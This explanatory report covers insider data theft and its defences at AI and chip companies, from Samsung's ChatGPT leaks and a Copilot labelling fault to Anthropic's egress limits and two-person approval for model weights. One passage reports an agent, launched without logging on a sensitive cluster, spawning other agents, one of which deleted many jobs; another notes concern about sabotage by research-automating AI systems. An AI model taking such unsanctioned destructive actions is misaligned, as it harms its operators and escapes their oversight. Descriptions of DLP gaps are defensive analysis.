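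Narrower access to documents reduces the number of people who can photograph them. It also leaves fewer suspects if a picture surfaces, and if only 20 people could open the plan it shows, investigators can interview all of them. Refused requests for access become a useful warning sign too. But narrower access makes some colleagues wait for permission and keeps others from learning that another team has already solved their problem. It also does little against people who need the material for their jobs, and prosecutors allege that all three engineers in the Google case used access their employment gave them.

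### How much a camera can carry

A screen of dense text holds about 50 lines of 100 characters, or 5,000 characters, so 24 photographs could hold up to 120,000 characters, about 20,000 words. Three hundred photographs of one page each would cover about 13 documents as long as the average one in the charges against Ding. That could easily include the important parts of a chip design. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous recorded speech comes to 1.4 million words.

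Whether photographing source code is practical depends on what the thief wants. A repository of a million lines would take 20,000 photographs at 50 lines each, and someone would then have to convert them back into working code. But a short function containing a new training method might fit in a single photograph.

Model weights are far too large to photograph as readable digits. At two digits per byte, a screen of 5,000 characters shows 2,500 bytes, so copying the 200-gigabyte model from the first section would take 80 million photographs, or about two and a half years at one photograph per second, day and night.

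## Samsung and Microsoft: confidential material in AI assistants

In March 2023, employees in Samsung Electronics' chip division sent confidential material to ChatGPT at least three times in under 20 days. They wanted help with their work, but the chatbot ran on another company's servers. Samsung soon banned such tools, but in 2026 it began giving ChatGPT to all its staff in Korea. Employers now want staff to use AI assistants for confidential work, which makes the assistants harder to police than USB drives.

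### Samsung's ban and its reversal

Samsung's chip division allowed employees to use ChatGPT on 11 March 2023, and a Korean magazine reported the leaks on 30 March, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 768*. Tom's Hardware described the three cases. One employee submitted source code to fix errors, and another submitted test patterns for finding defective chips and asked for improvements. A third transcribed a meeting recording with a different app, Naver Clova, then gave the transcript to ChatGPT to prepare a presentation. The reports do not explain how Samsung found out.

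Samsung first limited each question to 1,024 bytes and planned to investigate the employees, according to a translation of the magazine's report that the blogger Dissent posted in *Concerns turned into reality* (2023). The limit leaves room for about 20 lines of code, or about 340 Korean characters at the usual three bytes each. It would have stopped anyone from pasting in a whole meeting transcript at once, but not from pasting in a short function or splitting a longer program across several questions.

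Around 1 May, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company computers, tablets, phones and internal networks. It explained in a memo that text on outside servers is hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users (The Star, *Samsung bans staff’s AI use after spotting ChatGPT data leak*, 2023). *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that Samsung confirmed sending the memo to its consumer-device division, although the reported leaks came from the chip division. Samsung also asked staff not to enter company information into chatbots on their own devices, and said it was working on ways to block uploads.

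A company can easily block a chatbot's address on its own network, but Samsung's ban led some employees to move work to their personal phones, use AI there and move the results back to their PCs, according to Dong-Ilbo's *삼성 30년만의 대변혁…“모든 업무에 외부 AI 도입한다”* (2026). Samsung could have inspected a prompt typed on a work computer, but not one typed on a private phone. An endpoint agent might still have logged the transfer to the phone, depending on how the employee made it.

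In 2026, Samsung is approving particular AI services and controlling how staff use them. *삼성전자, 외부 AI 허용…임원 합숙 교육도 실시* (곽, 2026) reported that 2,500 employees tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from April, and that Samsung decided to give access only to staff who had completed security training. The consumer-device division opened all three services to employees on 12 June, according to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). Nine days later, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, including those in the chip division, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

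Samsung told Dong-A Ilbo that it would buy the services under business contracts with separate security terms. The newspaper's industry sources expected it to choose versions whose providers do not train models on customers' data. Such versions address the fear that a chatbot will repeat Samsung's code to a stranger, but the code still goes to an outside server. Fifteen other companies in the Samsung group began hiring AI security staff in June, whose duties included preventing data leaks and monitoring AI use, according to 서 in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전*.

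### The Copilot fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's work email and files. A company can set a DLP rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with a chosen confidentiality label. In early 2026 these rules failed for two email folders, and Copilot Chat summarised messages it should have skipped.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), which quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault does not appear to have affected other folders. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February. It is unclear when the fault began, but it lasted at least the three weeks between the first report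 and the fix.

Microsoft told the BBC that the Copilot fault showed users only information they already had permission to see (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). England's National Health Service, which had posted a notice about the fault, said that the emails remained accessible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message can include the thread it replies to, so Copilot may also have processed text that other people wrote.

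Ding's pasting removed the origin information that Google's tool relied on, but the Outlook messages kept their labels and Copilot processed them anyway. A label protects a file only if every program that opens the file checks and enforces it. Each new assistant, search tool or backup program adds another check that can fail. Encryption is stronger because a program can't read the file without the key, but an assistant that runs with an employee's permissions may be able to use that employee's key.

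Companies can easily test for this fault. After Microsoft had fixed it, Office 365 IT Pros sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. A company that regularly ran the same test in every folder, and with every assistant it uses, would have had a good chance of discovering the fault on its own.

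A second safeguard is to exclude whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, which doesn't depend on anyone labelling each file correctly. This also helps with documents that too many people can open. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' concern that employees often have permission to see far more than they should. Ding's lawyers claimed that 160,000 people could open many of the charged documents. If that many people can open a chip design, few will come across it by browsing, but an assistant can find it for any of them in response to a single question.

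### From the clipboard to the chatbot

Suppose an engineer on a company laptop pastes forty lines of confidential source code into a chatbot in a browser. What the company can see of the text changes at each step.

1. The engineer copies the lines from the file. The endpoint agent can apply its clipboard rule.
2. The engineer pastes the lines into the page. In a supported browser, the agent can check the pasted text, though without the file's label, and block it or show a warning.
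3. The browser encrypts the message and sends it. A filter that works only on site names can allow or block the chatbot for everyone, but it can't read the message. A proxy that decrypts traffic can read the message and compare it with the company's code, although a general code detector may ignore it, as Cloudflare's does with code in chat messages.
4. The chatbot provider receives and may store the message. The company's agent and proxy have no access to the provider's servers, so what the company can learn from then on depends on who controls the account.

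With a company account, the employer can monitor messages after employees send them. OpenAI connects ChatGPT Enterprise to compliance software that can preserve conversations for legal proceedings, or find sensitive data in them and delete it. This remedy, which Samsung lacked in 2023, works only after the text has reached OpenAI. Copilot can apply some rules earlier. Microsoft lists controls that block prompts containing sensitive information, stop a prompt from triggering an outside web search, and exclude labelled files and emails from outside the organisation.

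If an employee uses a personal account, the employer can't retrieve or delete the conversation without the employee's help or a court order. The web address, browser and pasted text may all be the same as in approved use.

### Keeping personal accounts out

A decrypting proxy can distinguish company accounts from personal ones. It adds a header, a line of technical information sent with a web request, that contains the company's workspace ID. The service refuses the request if the employee is not logged in to that workspace. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists headers for ChatGPT and Claude, as well as Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox. A company could use the same method to block uploads to personal Google accounts, such as Ding's, without blocking staff from using the company's Google Drive.

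The method works only for traffic that crosses the proxy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes in its instructions for government customers that a request without the header is not restricted. A laptop at home that connects directly to the internet can therefore reach a personal account. One solution is to add the header on the laptop itself. *Blocking ChatGPT Personal*, from dope.security, advertises this approach as working on or off the company network.

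Inspecting app traffic takes extra setup because some apps accept only certificates on a built-in list and reject the one a company's proxy uses. For the ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps, OpenAI tells companies to add their certificates to that list and distribute them to managed devices. These controls don't reach an employee's own phone on a mobile network, and neither did Samsung's ban.

An assistant can also collect company data without the employee pasting anything. A connector links a chatbot account to a service such as Gmail or Slack, so the assistant can read messages there. If an employee links a work mailbox to a personal Claude account, the messages travel between two cloud providers, bypassing the laptop's agent and the company's proxy. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that prevents this for supported services. PromptArmor,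 a security company, warns that the setting does not cover many connectors. For those, the employer has to restrict or review outside applications in the mail or chat service itself.

### Coding agents and approved traffic

A coding agent is a program that reads files in a repository, sends parts of them to an AI model and uses the replies to edit the code. The model usually runs on an outside server, so the agent routinely sends source code there. Because the engineer doesn't paste or upload anything by hand, rules that monitor the clipboard and browser don't detect these transfers.

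An endpoint agent may still record which program read the files and which address it contacted. A decrypting proxy can read the request if the coding agent accepts the proxy's certificate. If the coding agent runs on a remote server, the company needs the same server logs and limits on destination addresses that it needs for an engineer's own transfers from that server.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 engineers each have a coding agent that makes 300 requests a day, and each request contains 20,000 characters of company code. Each agent would send six million characters a day. A repository of a million lines, at 40 characters a line, contains 40 million characters, so in seven working days each agent would send as much text as the whole repository, though much of it would be repeated. A content fingerprint that recognises passages of 100 characters could correctly match all 600,000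 daily requests, even though almost all of them would be harmless.

Matching content and counting bytes are therefore nearly useless for finding a leak within an approved service. The account used is a better signal, as it is with ordinary uploads of code. Anthropic's account restriction also covers logins with API keys, the credentials that programs use, according to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*. PromptArmor describes a setting that forces users to log in to their company's Claude organisation.

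Fingerprints remain useful for files that the company doesn't want any outside assistant to process, such as those describing an unreleased training method. The company can block these files even for approved accounts, or keep them in a repository where it doesn't allow coding agents. Engineers working on these files would then lose AI help, so the list of restricted files needs to stay short.

### Stored conversations as evidence

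File logs can show that an employee copied something, but rarely why. A conversation with an AI assistant may record what the employee was trying to do and what they knew. For example, investigators linked prompts about a hidden recorder to an account associated with Alfozan's wife.

Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, is using such records against a former senior engineer. Its complaint, filed in New York on 10 November 2026, alleges that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a rival startup, Rumor. The chatbot allegedly warned him that he would be "toast" if he took Dorsia's confidential information, and he allegedly ignored the warning, according to *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* (Varona, 2026). If the allegations are true, the chats are good evidence that he knew the risk, but Dorsia would still need file logs or an examination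 of his devices to prove that he copied any particular file.

Dorsia probably obtained the conversations because it paid for the account. If an employee uses a personal account, the employer may have to request the conversations during a lawsuit. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* predicts that such requests will cover prompts, answers and the type of account. It also describes a February 2026 ruling by a federal judge in New York that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though the defendant later shared them with his lawyer.

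Chat records can also weaken an employer's trade-secret claim. In January 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by a woman who said OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public chatbot. He found that she had not made reasonable efforts to keep the ideas secret, because she had shared them with a company that had no duty of confidentiality. Mondaq warns that one employee's use of a personal account could undermine a company's claim in the same way. An employer whose staff broke a clear rule should have a better argument than someone who disclosed her own ideas, particularly if it had tried to block personal accounts. The ruling did not address business services with confidentiality terms.

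Routinely reading employees' chats would be more intrusive than logging their file transfers, because people ask assistants about their health, their managers and whether to look for another job. Searching for talk of resigning would flag many people who don't intend to take anything, and could drive others back to using assistants on their own phones. A less intrusive policy is to keep the conversations for a fixed period and open them only when investigators have a reason to, based on a file log or a tip.

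## Anthropic: limits on outbound data to protect model weights

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit works by making large files slow to copy out, so it does little to protect source code or design documents, which are much smaller than weights. Anthropic has not published a test of how well the limit works, and the security standard that includes the limit does not cover the employees with the most access to the weights.

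### How the limit works

Anthropic's limit on outbound data is part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Some of these protections make it harder to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others guard the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without those safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Many follow the practice of other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considers the limit on outbound data more experimental.

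The limit slows the theft of model weights and makes it easier to detect, because sustained heavy traffic is unusual on a restricted connection. Security systems can block the transfer once they detect it.

Anthropic called the first version of its limits "preliminary". It expected the rates to become low enough over time that even someone who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. This implies they were not yet that low in May 2025. The company has not published the rates, which is reasonable because a thief could plan around them.

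Setting a limit also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It reports that this improved its detection and response, which is plausible because a company has to know what its normal traffic looks like to recognise anything unusual.

### Size divided by rate

The time needed to copy a model follows from a simple formula:

**time = size ÷ rate**

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection, takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

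The table applies the formula to some of the files in earlier sections. The last row is there because Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes the company's weights as "multi-terabyte".

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repository of a million lines of code | 40 megabytes | Under a second | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
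| Ding's 4,374 screenshots, at a megabyte each | 4.4 gigabytes | 3.5 seconds | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 100 billion weights at two bytes each | 200 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Three trillion weights at one byte each | 3 terabytes | 40 minutes | 2.8 days | 278 days |

Smaller copies of a model shorten these times in proportion.

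Limiting outbound traffic protects model weights only if the company stops a copy before it finishes. The highest safe rate is therefore the size of the weights divided by the time the company needs to detect and stop a copy. xAI took 17 days to find Li's alleged upload. A company that slow would have to cap outbound traffic at about 5.4 megabits a second to prevent a full copy of a one-terabyte model. Google took 587 days to find Ding's first upload, which would require a cap of about 0.16 megabits a second, too slow for a video call. A company that reliably stopped a copy within an hour could allow more than 2,000 megabits a second, which would interfere less with employees' work.

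A thief who is interrupted partway also gains less from weights than from documents, because a model with half its weights missing won't normally run, while half of a chip specification can still be very useful to a competitor.

### Why size helps the defender

A chatbot's servers have to send its answers to customers, and answers are mostly text. Suppose a service sends a billion replies a day, each of 2,000 bytes. That is 2 terabytes a day, or about 185 megabits a second. If 1,000 servers share the work, each sends less than 0.2 megabits a second on average. The company could then cap each server at 1 megabit a second, about five times the average, to allow for busy periods. At that rate, a single server would need about three months to send a one-terabyte model.

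A cap on total outbound data would be much weaker, because the whole service sends out as much data as the model's weights contain every 12 hours, and a copy spread across all of that traffic might not look unusual. The company therefore needs limits on individual servers and a running total of the data sent to each outside address. An ordinary customer receives a few pages of text a day, so an address that has received 50 gigabytes should be easy to find.

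A limit on outbound data works best for a system with one narrow use. Researchers, however, move training data, test results and logs in and out of their clusters, often in large files. A limit strict enough to protect the weights on these clusters would delay their work unless the company gave those transfers a separate route.

### Where weights have to move

Companies regularly copy a model's weights from the cluster that trained it to the data centres that serve it, some of which belong to other companies. In February 2026 Anthropic listed its own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as serving its main models. It also supplied versions for US national security work on separate Amazon clouds for secret and top-secret material.

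At 1 megabit a second, a new model would take three months to reach each of these places. The limit therefore needs exceptions for fast transfers, and each exception is an approved route for sending out the model weights. The company can make an exception safer by restricting it to one destination, opening it only for a planned transfer and checking afterwards that the number of bytes sent matches the plan. In May 2025 Anthropic still listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work.

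By February 2026 Anthropic also had a rule in its cloud accounts that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. This would help if an insider tried to copy weights over a fast route to a personal cloud account. The rule doesn't depend on transfer speed, so it also covers copies too small to trigger the egress limit.

### Approval by a second person

An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An insider acting alone can't simply open the files, and the request leaves a record of who asked, who agreed and why. None of the insiders in the earlier cases is known to have needed a colleague's approval for the files they copied.

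People who approve hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading them. Anthropic has seen a similar problem with its AI coding agent, which asks employees to approve commands before running them. The company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Almost every command is harmless, so reviewers grow less cautious. Requests for weights should be much rarer, which makes careful review easier to sustain, but Anthropic hasn't published how many requests reviewers receive or refuse.

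Several of the other controls mainly stop outsiders. Hardware keys protect against fake login pages, and an hourly login requirement limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but an insider can log in again. Some controls also restrict insiders. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, so an employee can't connect a personal computer. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive systems from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

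In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) set out plans for two further measures that seem well suited to countering insiders. One was to plant decoys, including fake model weights. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a decoy, so false alarms should be very rare. The May 2025 report confirms that Anthropic uses decoys but not whether they include fake weights. The other was to give researchers tools that don't require direct access to the weights, so that an employee who can only send questions to a model has no file to copy.

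That second measure was evidently incomplete in February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists, as a possible project, a pilot in which staff would do all their work on models, including research and training, through a programming interface. In April Anthropic chose two other projects. Researchers often need to examine or change a model's weights directly, so working only through an interface would probably slow them considerably.

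### Administrators, drives and partners

Some administrators must be able to change the limit, and one of them could raise it to steal the weights. Requiring a second administrator to approve every change, and alerting a team that neither belongs to, would reduce this risk. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems, and cryptographic signatures that tie each change to its author. An unexplained increase in the limit should therefore be traceable, but a reviewer has to spot it quickly, because a terabyte can be copied out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

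An egress limit also has no effect on a drive that someone carries out of the building, and a 4-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The company has to rely on locked racks, searches, an inventory of drives and encryption, with the keys stored elsewhere so that a stolen drive is unreadable. Taking photographs is far too slow a way to copy weights. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it is building more of its own.

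Anthropic depends partly on a partner's controls when it uses that partner's cloud. Its 2025 standard requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration tests, access approvals and protection against their own insiders. Outsiders can't judge how well each partner meets these requirements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name, reports Anthropic's concern that it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity.

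The same commentary describes a smaller failure at a supplier. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights.

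### Which insiders the standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, a distinction based on access rather than technical skill. Basic insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover an engineer who follows the two-person procedure every week, even if that engineer knows nothing about hacking.

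Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind the standard, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That exclusion covered a skilled employee working for a foreign government, but not one who took the weights to a new employer or sold them. On 14 May, about a week before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, in what it called a minor revision.

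Insiders excluded from the standard still need a second person's approval, and the egress limit still applies to their traffic. But Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against them, although it does claim this for criminal hackers and corporate spies. If Ding and Li had had the same kind of access to weights that they had to documents and code, the standard would have excluded both.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log, reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threat that led to ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get around the safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats them, than to use stolen weights. It also said that relatively few employees could steal a model, so those employees did not significantly change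 the risk. For a second threat, AI systems that automate AI research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the systems themselves.

One weakness of the argument about numbers is that even if few people could steal the weights, a single thief who posts them online can supply everyone else. A spy or a competitor would have good reason to keep the weights private, and running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so the risk may still be low, but it depends on what the thief does with the weights.

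### Leaks by people who had permission

No insider appears to have been publicly charged with stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The charges against Ding concerned design documents, and xAI's lawsuits concern source code and other business information. The lack of charges is only weak evidence that the controls work, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer to settle it quietly.

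The two best-known leaks of model weights both involved copies that a company had deliberately given to outsiders. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download all four models, about 220 gigabytes in total. Meta tried to have some copies taken down, but thousands of people soon had the files.

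An egress limit at Meta would have made no difference, because Meta meant to send the weights. After that, only controls on the researchers' own computers or at their universities could have blocked a copy. Meta could have given each recipient a slightly different version so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source, but that would have helped only after the leak. The consequences for Meta seem to have been modest. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

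In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. He said the copy was watermarked but not whether the watermark had identified the customer. Mistral did not demand the model's removal, and Mensch suggested that the uploader consider giving credit.

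Neither leaked model was as sensitive as the ones Anthropic protects under ASL-3. Anthropic's ordinary customers send requests to a server and never receive the weights, which prevents leaks like Meta's and Mistral's, except through the cloud partners that run the models. The LLaMA leak also shows how quickly one authorised person can spread a model to thousands of people, and Anthropic doesn't account for this in its reasoning about insiders.

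### The policy in late 2026

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer sets out a fixed list of controls for future, more capable models. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

The industry recommendations go much further on insiders. Once AI can automate the work of leading research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, could do little to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, because it fears that less careful competitors would then set the pace of AI development.

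In practice, Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the scope of ASL-3, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. The report lists the same ten controls on weights as in February, including egress limits and two-person approval. Anthropic has redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The redactions may keep useful details from thieves, but they also mean outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limit has a serious gap.

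Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. In an incident described in the August report, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about it only from the deletion and had no monitoring record to confirm whether it was an accident. At the time of the report, this monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

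In the longer term, Anthropic aims to protect the weights from theft by isolating them from outside networks. In 2025 it described limits on outbound data as a step towards this. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the physical security such a system would need. Isolation makes theft over a network much harder, but the people who maintain the system still have to be trusted or supervised.

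### RAND's scale and the other companies

RAND, an American research institute, had recommended many of these measures a year before Anthropic announced its limit. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues advised companies to keep weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and set up programmes against insider threats. For protection against the most capable states, they recommended starting work on fully isolated networks and on physical limits to the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Anthropic describes its limit as a network-level restriction. A physical limit would be stronger because an administrator couldn't raise it by changing a setting.

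RAND also defined five security levels. Level 3 should withstand organised criminals and insiders, and level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states. A company that can't stop insiders with access to its weights has therefore not fully reached level 3. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with level 4 for models that reach its more dangerous capability thresholds.

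Google DeepMind uses the same scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security in line with level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind treats these as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. The framework doesn't specify controls, so it doesn't establish whether Google limits the rate of outbound traffic.

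OpenAI has published more about how its controls work. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company required several people to approve access to stored research weights and let its research systems connect only to listed internet addresses. An address list complements a rate limit because it blocks transfers to a personal account at any speed, while the rate limit slows copying to an approved partner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability, but doesn't specify a rate limit.

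### What California and the EU ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", so the description must cover insiders. The law does not set a minimum level of protection. A company could probably comply by describing its two-person approval and egress limit, even if neither would stop a determined administrator.

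The law's reporting duty is narrower, since developers have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee took a model to a competitor and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that provision. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a legislative proposal from June 2026, would remove that condition and count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

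The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories that make the most capable models must define which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders. Under the code, they should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. They must also report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within about five days, even if no one has been injured.

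The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights. These are largely the same people as the "sophisticated insiders" in ASL-3. A background check may reveal debts or a false employment history, but it would probably not have flagged someone like Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Continuous vetting might do better. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a pilot of it for high-risk roles among its possible projects, but chose two others.

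## Controlled tests: what the tools catch and how many false alarms they raise

Published tests suggest that DLP tools stop most accidental leaks but are easy to bypass deliberately. The evidence is thin. Two research teams tested commercial products in 2015, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test in 2025 or 2026. Studies of software that looks for unusual behaviour report better results against deliberate theft, but they also show how many innocent people it flags.

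### Two product tests from 2015

Four researchers in Switzerland ran the more detailed test, published in a magazine of the engineering association IEEE. They installed endpoint products from three major vendors, which they did not name, and gave each product the same three rules. One rule blocked anything containing an email address, and the other two each blocked a made-up keyword. The researchers then tried to send test data to a web server by pasting text into web forms and sending files in seven formats, including Word, PDF and three kinds of compressed file.

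| What the researchers sent | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into a web page | Blocked | Missed | Blocked |
| Files uploaded in the usual way | Blocked six of seven formats | Blocked all seven, but missed one keyword in two of them | Blocked all seven |
| Files that the web page altered before sending | Missed | Blocked | Missed |
| Unaltered files sent by a program other than the browser | Blocked six of seven formats | Missed | Blocked all seven |
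| Altered files sent by such a program | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three products would have stopped most employees who uploaded the wrong file by mistake, but each had a gap that an insider could use without special access to the computer. Products A and C checked files as they left the computer, so they didn't recognise a file that had changed on the way. Product B checked files when the browser opened them, before any change, but ignored the clipboard and all other programs.

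Combining B's file check with the clipboard check in A and C would have closed both gaps in the browser. The combined check would still fail if the insider had first altered the file in another program, though an endpoint agent could log that program creating the new file. The researchers found no combination that would stop someone with full control of the computer, because that person could switch the agent off. A proxy elsewhere on the network would still record the connection, which would help investigators even if the proxy couldn't read the data.

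One vendor claimed that its product dealt with leaks by insiders and malware, but the researchers found this to be false. Trade magazines had rated some of the products highly in reviews that did not specify what kind of attacker the products should stop.

The other test reached a similar conclusion. Ghorbanian, Fryklund and Axelsson (2015), in *Do Data Loss Prevention Systems Really Work?*, evaluated four systems, three of them in detail, and found considerable weaknesses in how well they stopped leaks and resisted being disabled. A company can partly make up for the second weakness by watching for agents that stop reporting and investigating when the laptop is still active, for example fetching email.

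The Swiss test used rules that are easy to enforce, since a keyword is either in the file or not. It did not cover content fingerprints, source code, model weights, or copying to USB drives and network storage, and it did not count false alarms. The individual results are also out of date, because the products have changed since 2015. Microsoft's current agent, for example, monitors browser uploads and the clipboard. But a tool can still block one route and miss another. Intel's software allegedly blocked a copy to an external drive but then allowed thousands of files to be copied to a network device.

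### What laboratories test now

Independent laboratories still test security products regularly, but for other purposes. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026) covers 16 vendors, including Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and measures protection against malware, effect on speed and false positives. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) covers simulated attacks from outside, in which exfiltration may be one of the last steps. Neither measures whether a product would stop an employee from copying a design document.

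Researchers who want to fill this gap have few products whose workings they can inspect. Commercial vendors rarely explain how their detection works, and *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) notes that two open-source alternatives, OpenDLP and MyDLP, have not been actively maintained since 2015 and 2016. An AI company choosing a product has to run its own trial or rely on vendors' figures, such as the 98 per cent that Netwrix advertises for recognising programming languages.

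A trial on invented files can give misleading results. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compares three scanners that search code for passwords and access keys, a task similar to DLP pattern matching. The study's main scanner had the worst precision on harmless samples written for the test. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, it raised the fewest alerts, at 0.034 per thousand lines, compared with 0.208 and 0.233 for the other two. All ten of its alerts were false. Much of the difference came from one project, the scanner's own code. On the remaining three projects, it raised 10 alerts and the other two raised 12 and 27. An AI company should therefore test scanners on several of its own repositories.

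Interviews with staff at critical-infrastructure organisations in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) give some idea of what DLP catches in practice. One organisation reported more than 1,300 DLP events in a month. The incidents participants described mostly involved employees uploading work material to public AI tools, and none involved deliberate theft. That fits the 2015 results, although participants could only describe leaks that somebody had noticed.

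### Employees who played thieves

Researchers have too few real thefts to study, so some have asked employees to act them out. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has run the best-known experiments. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) presents early results from one of them, along with a trial of a detection system called Elicit.

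In the experiment, 61 MITRE employees had ten hours over seven days to collect information on a topic, using a laptop that recorded what they did. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two roles, and both groups imagined that they had money problems. In the "malicious" role, they had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a contract. In the "benign" role, they were doing research for an important team and could earn a promotion. Participants believed they were testing software against keystroke logging, and the person supervising them did not know the hypotheses either.

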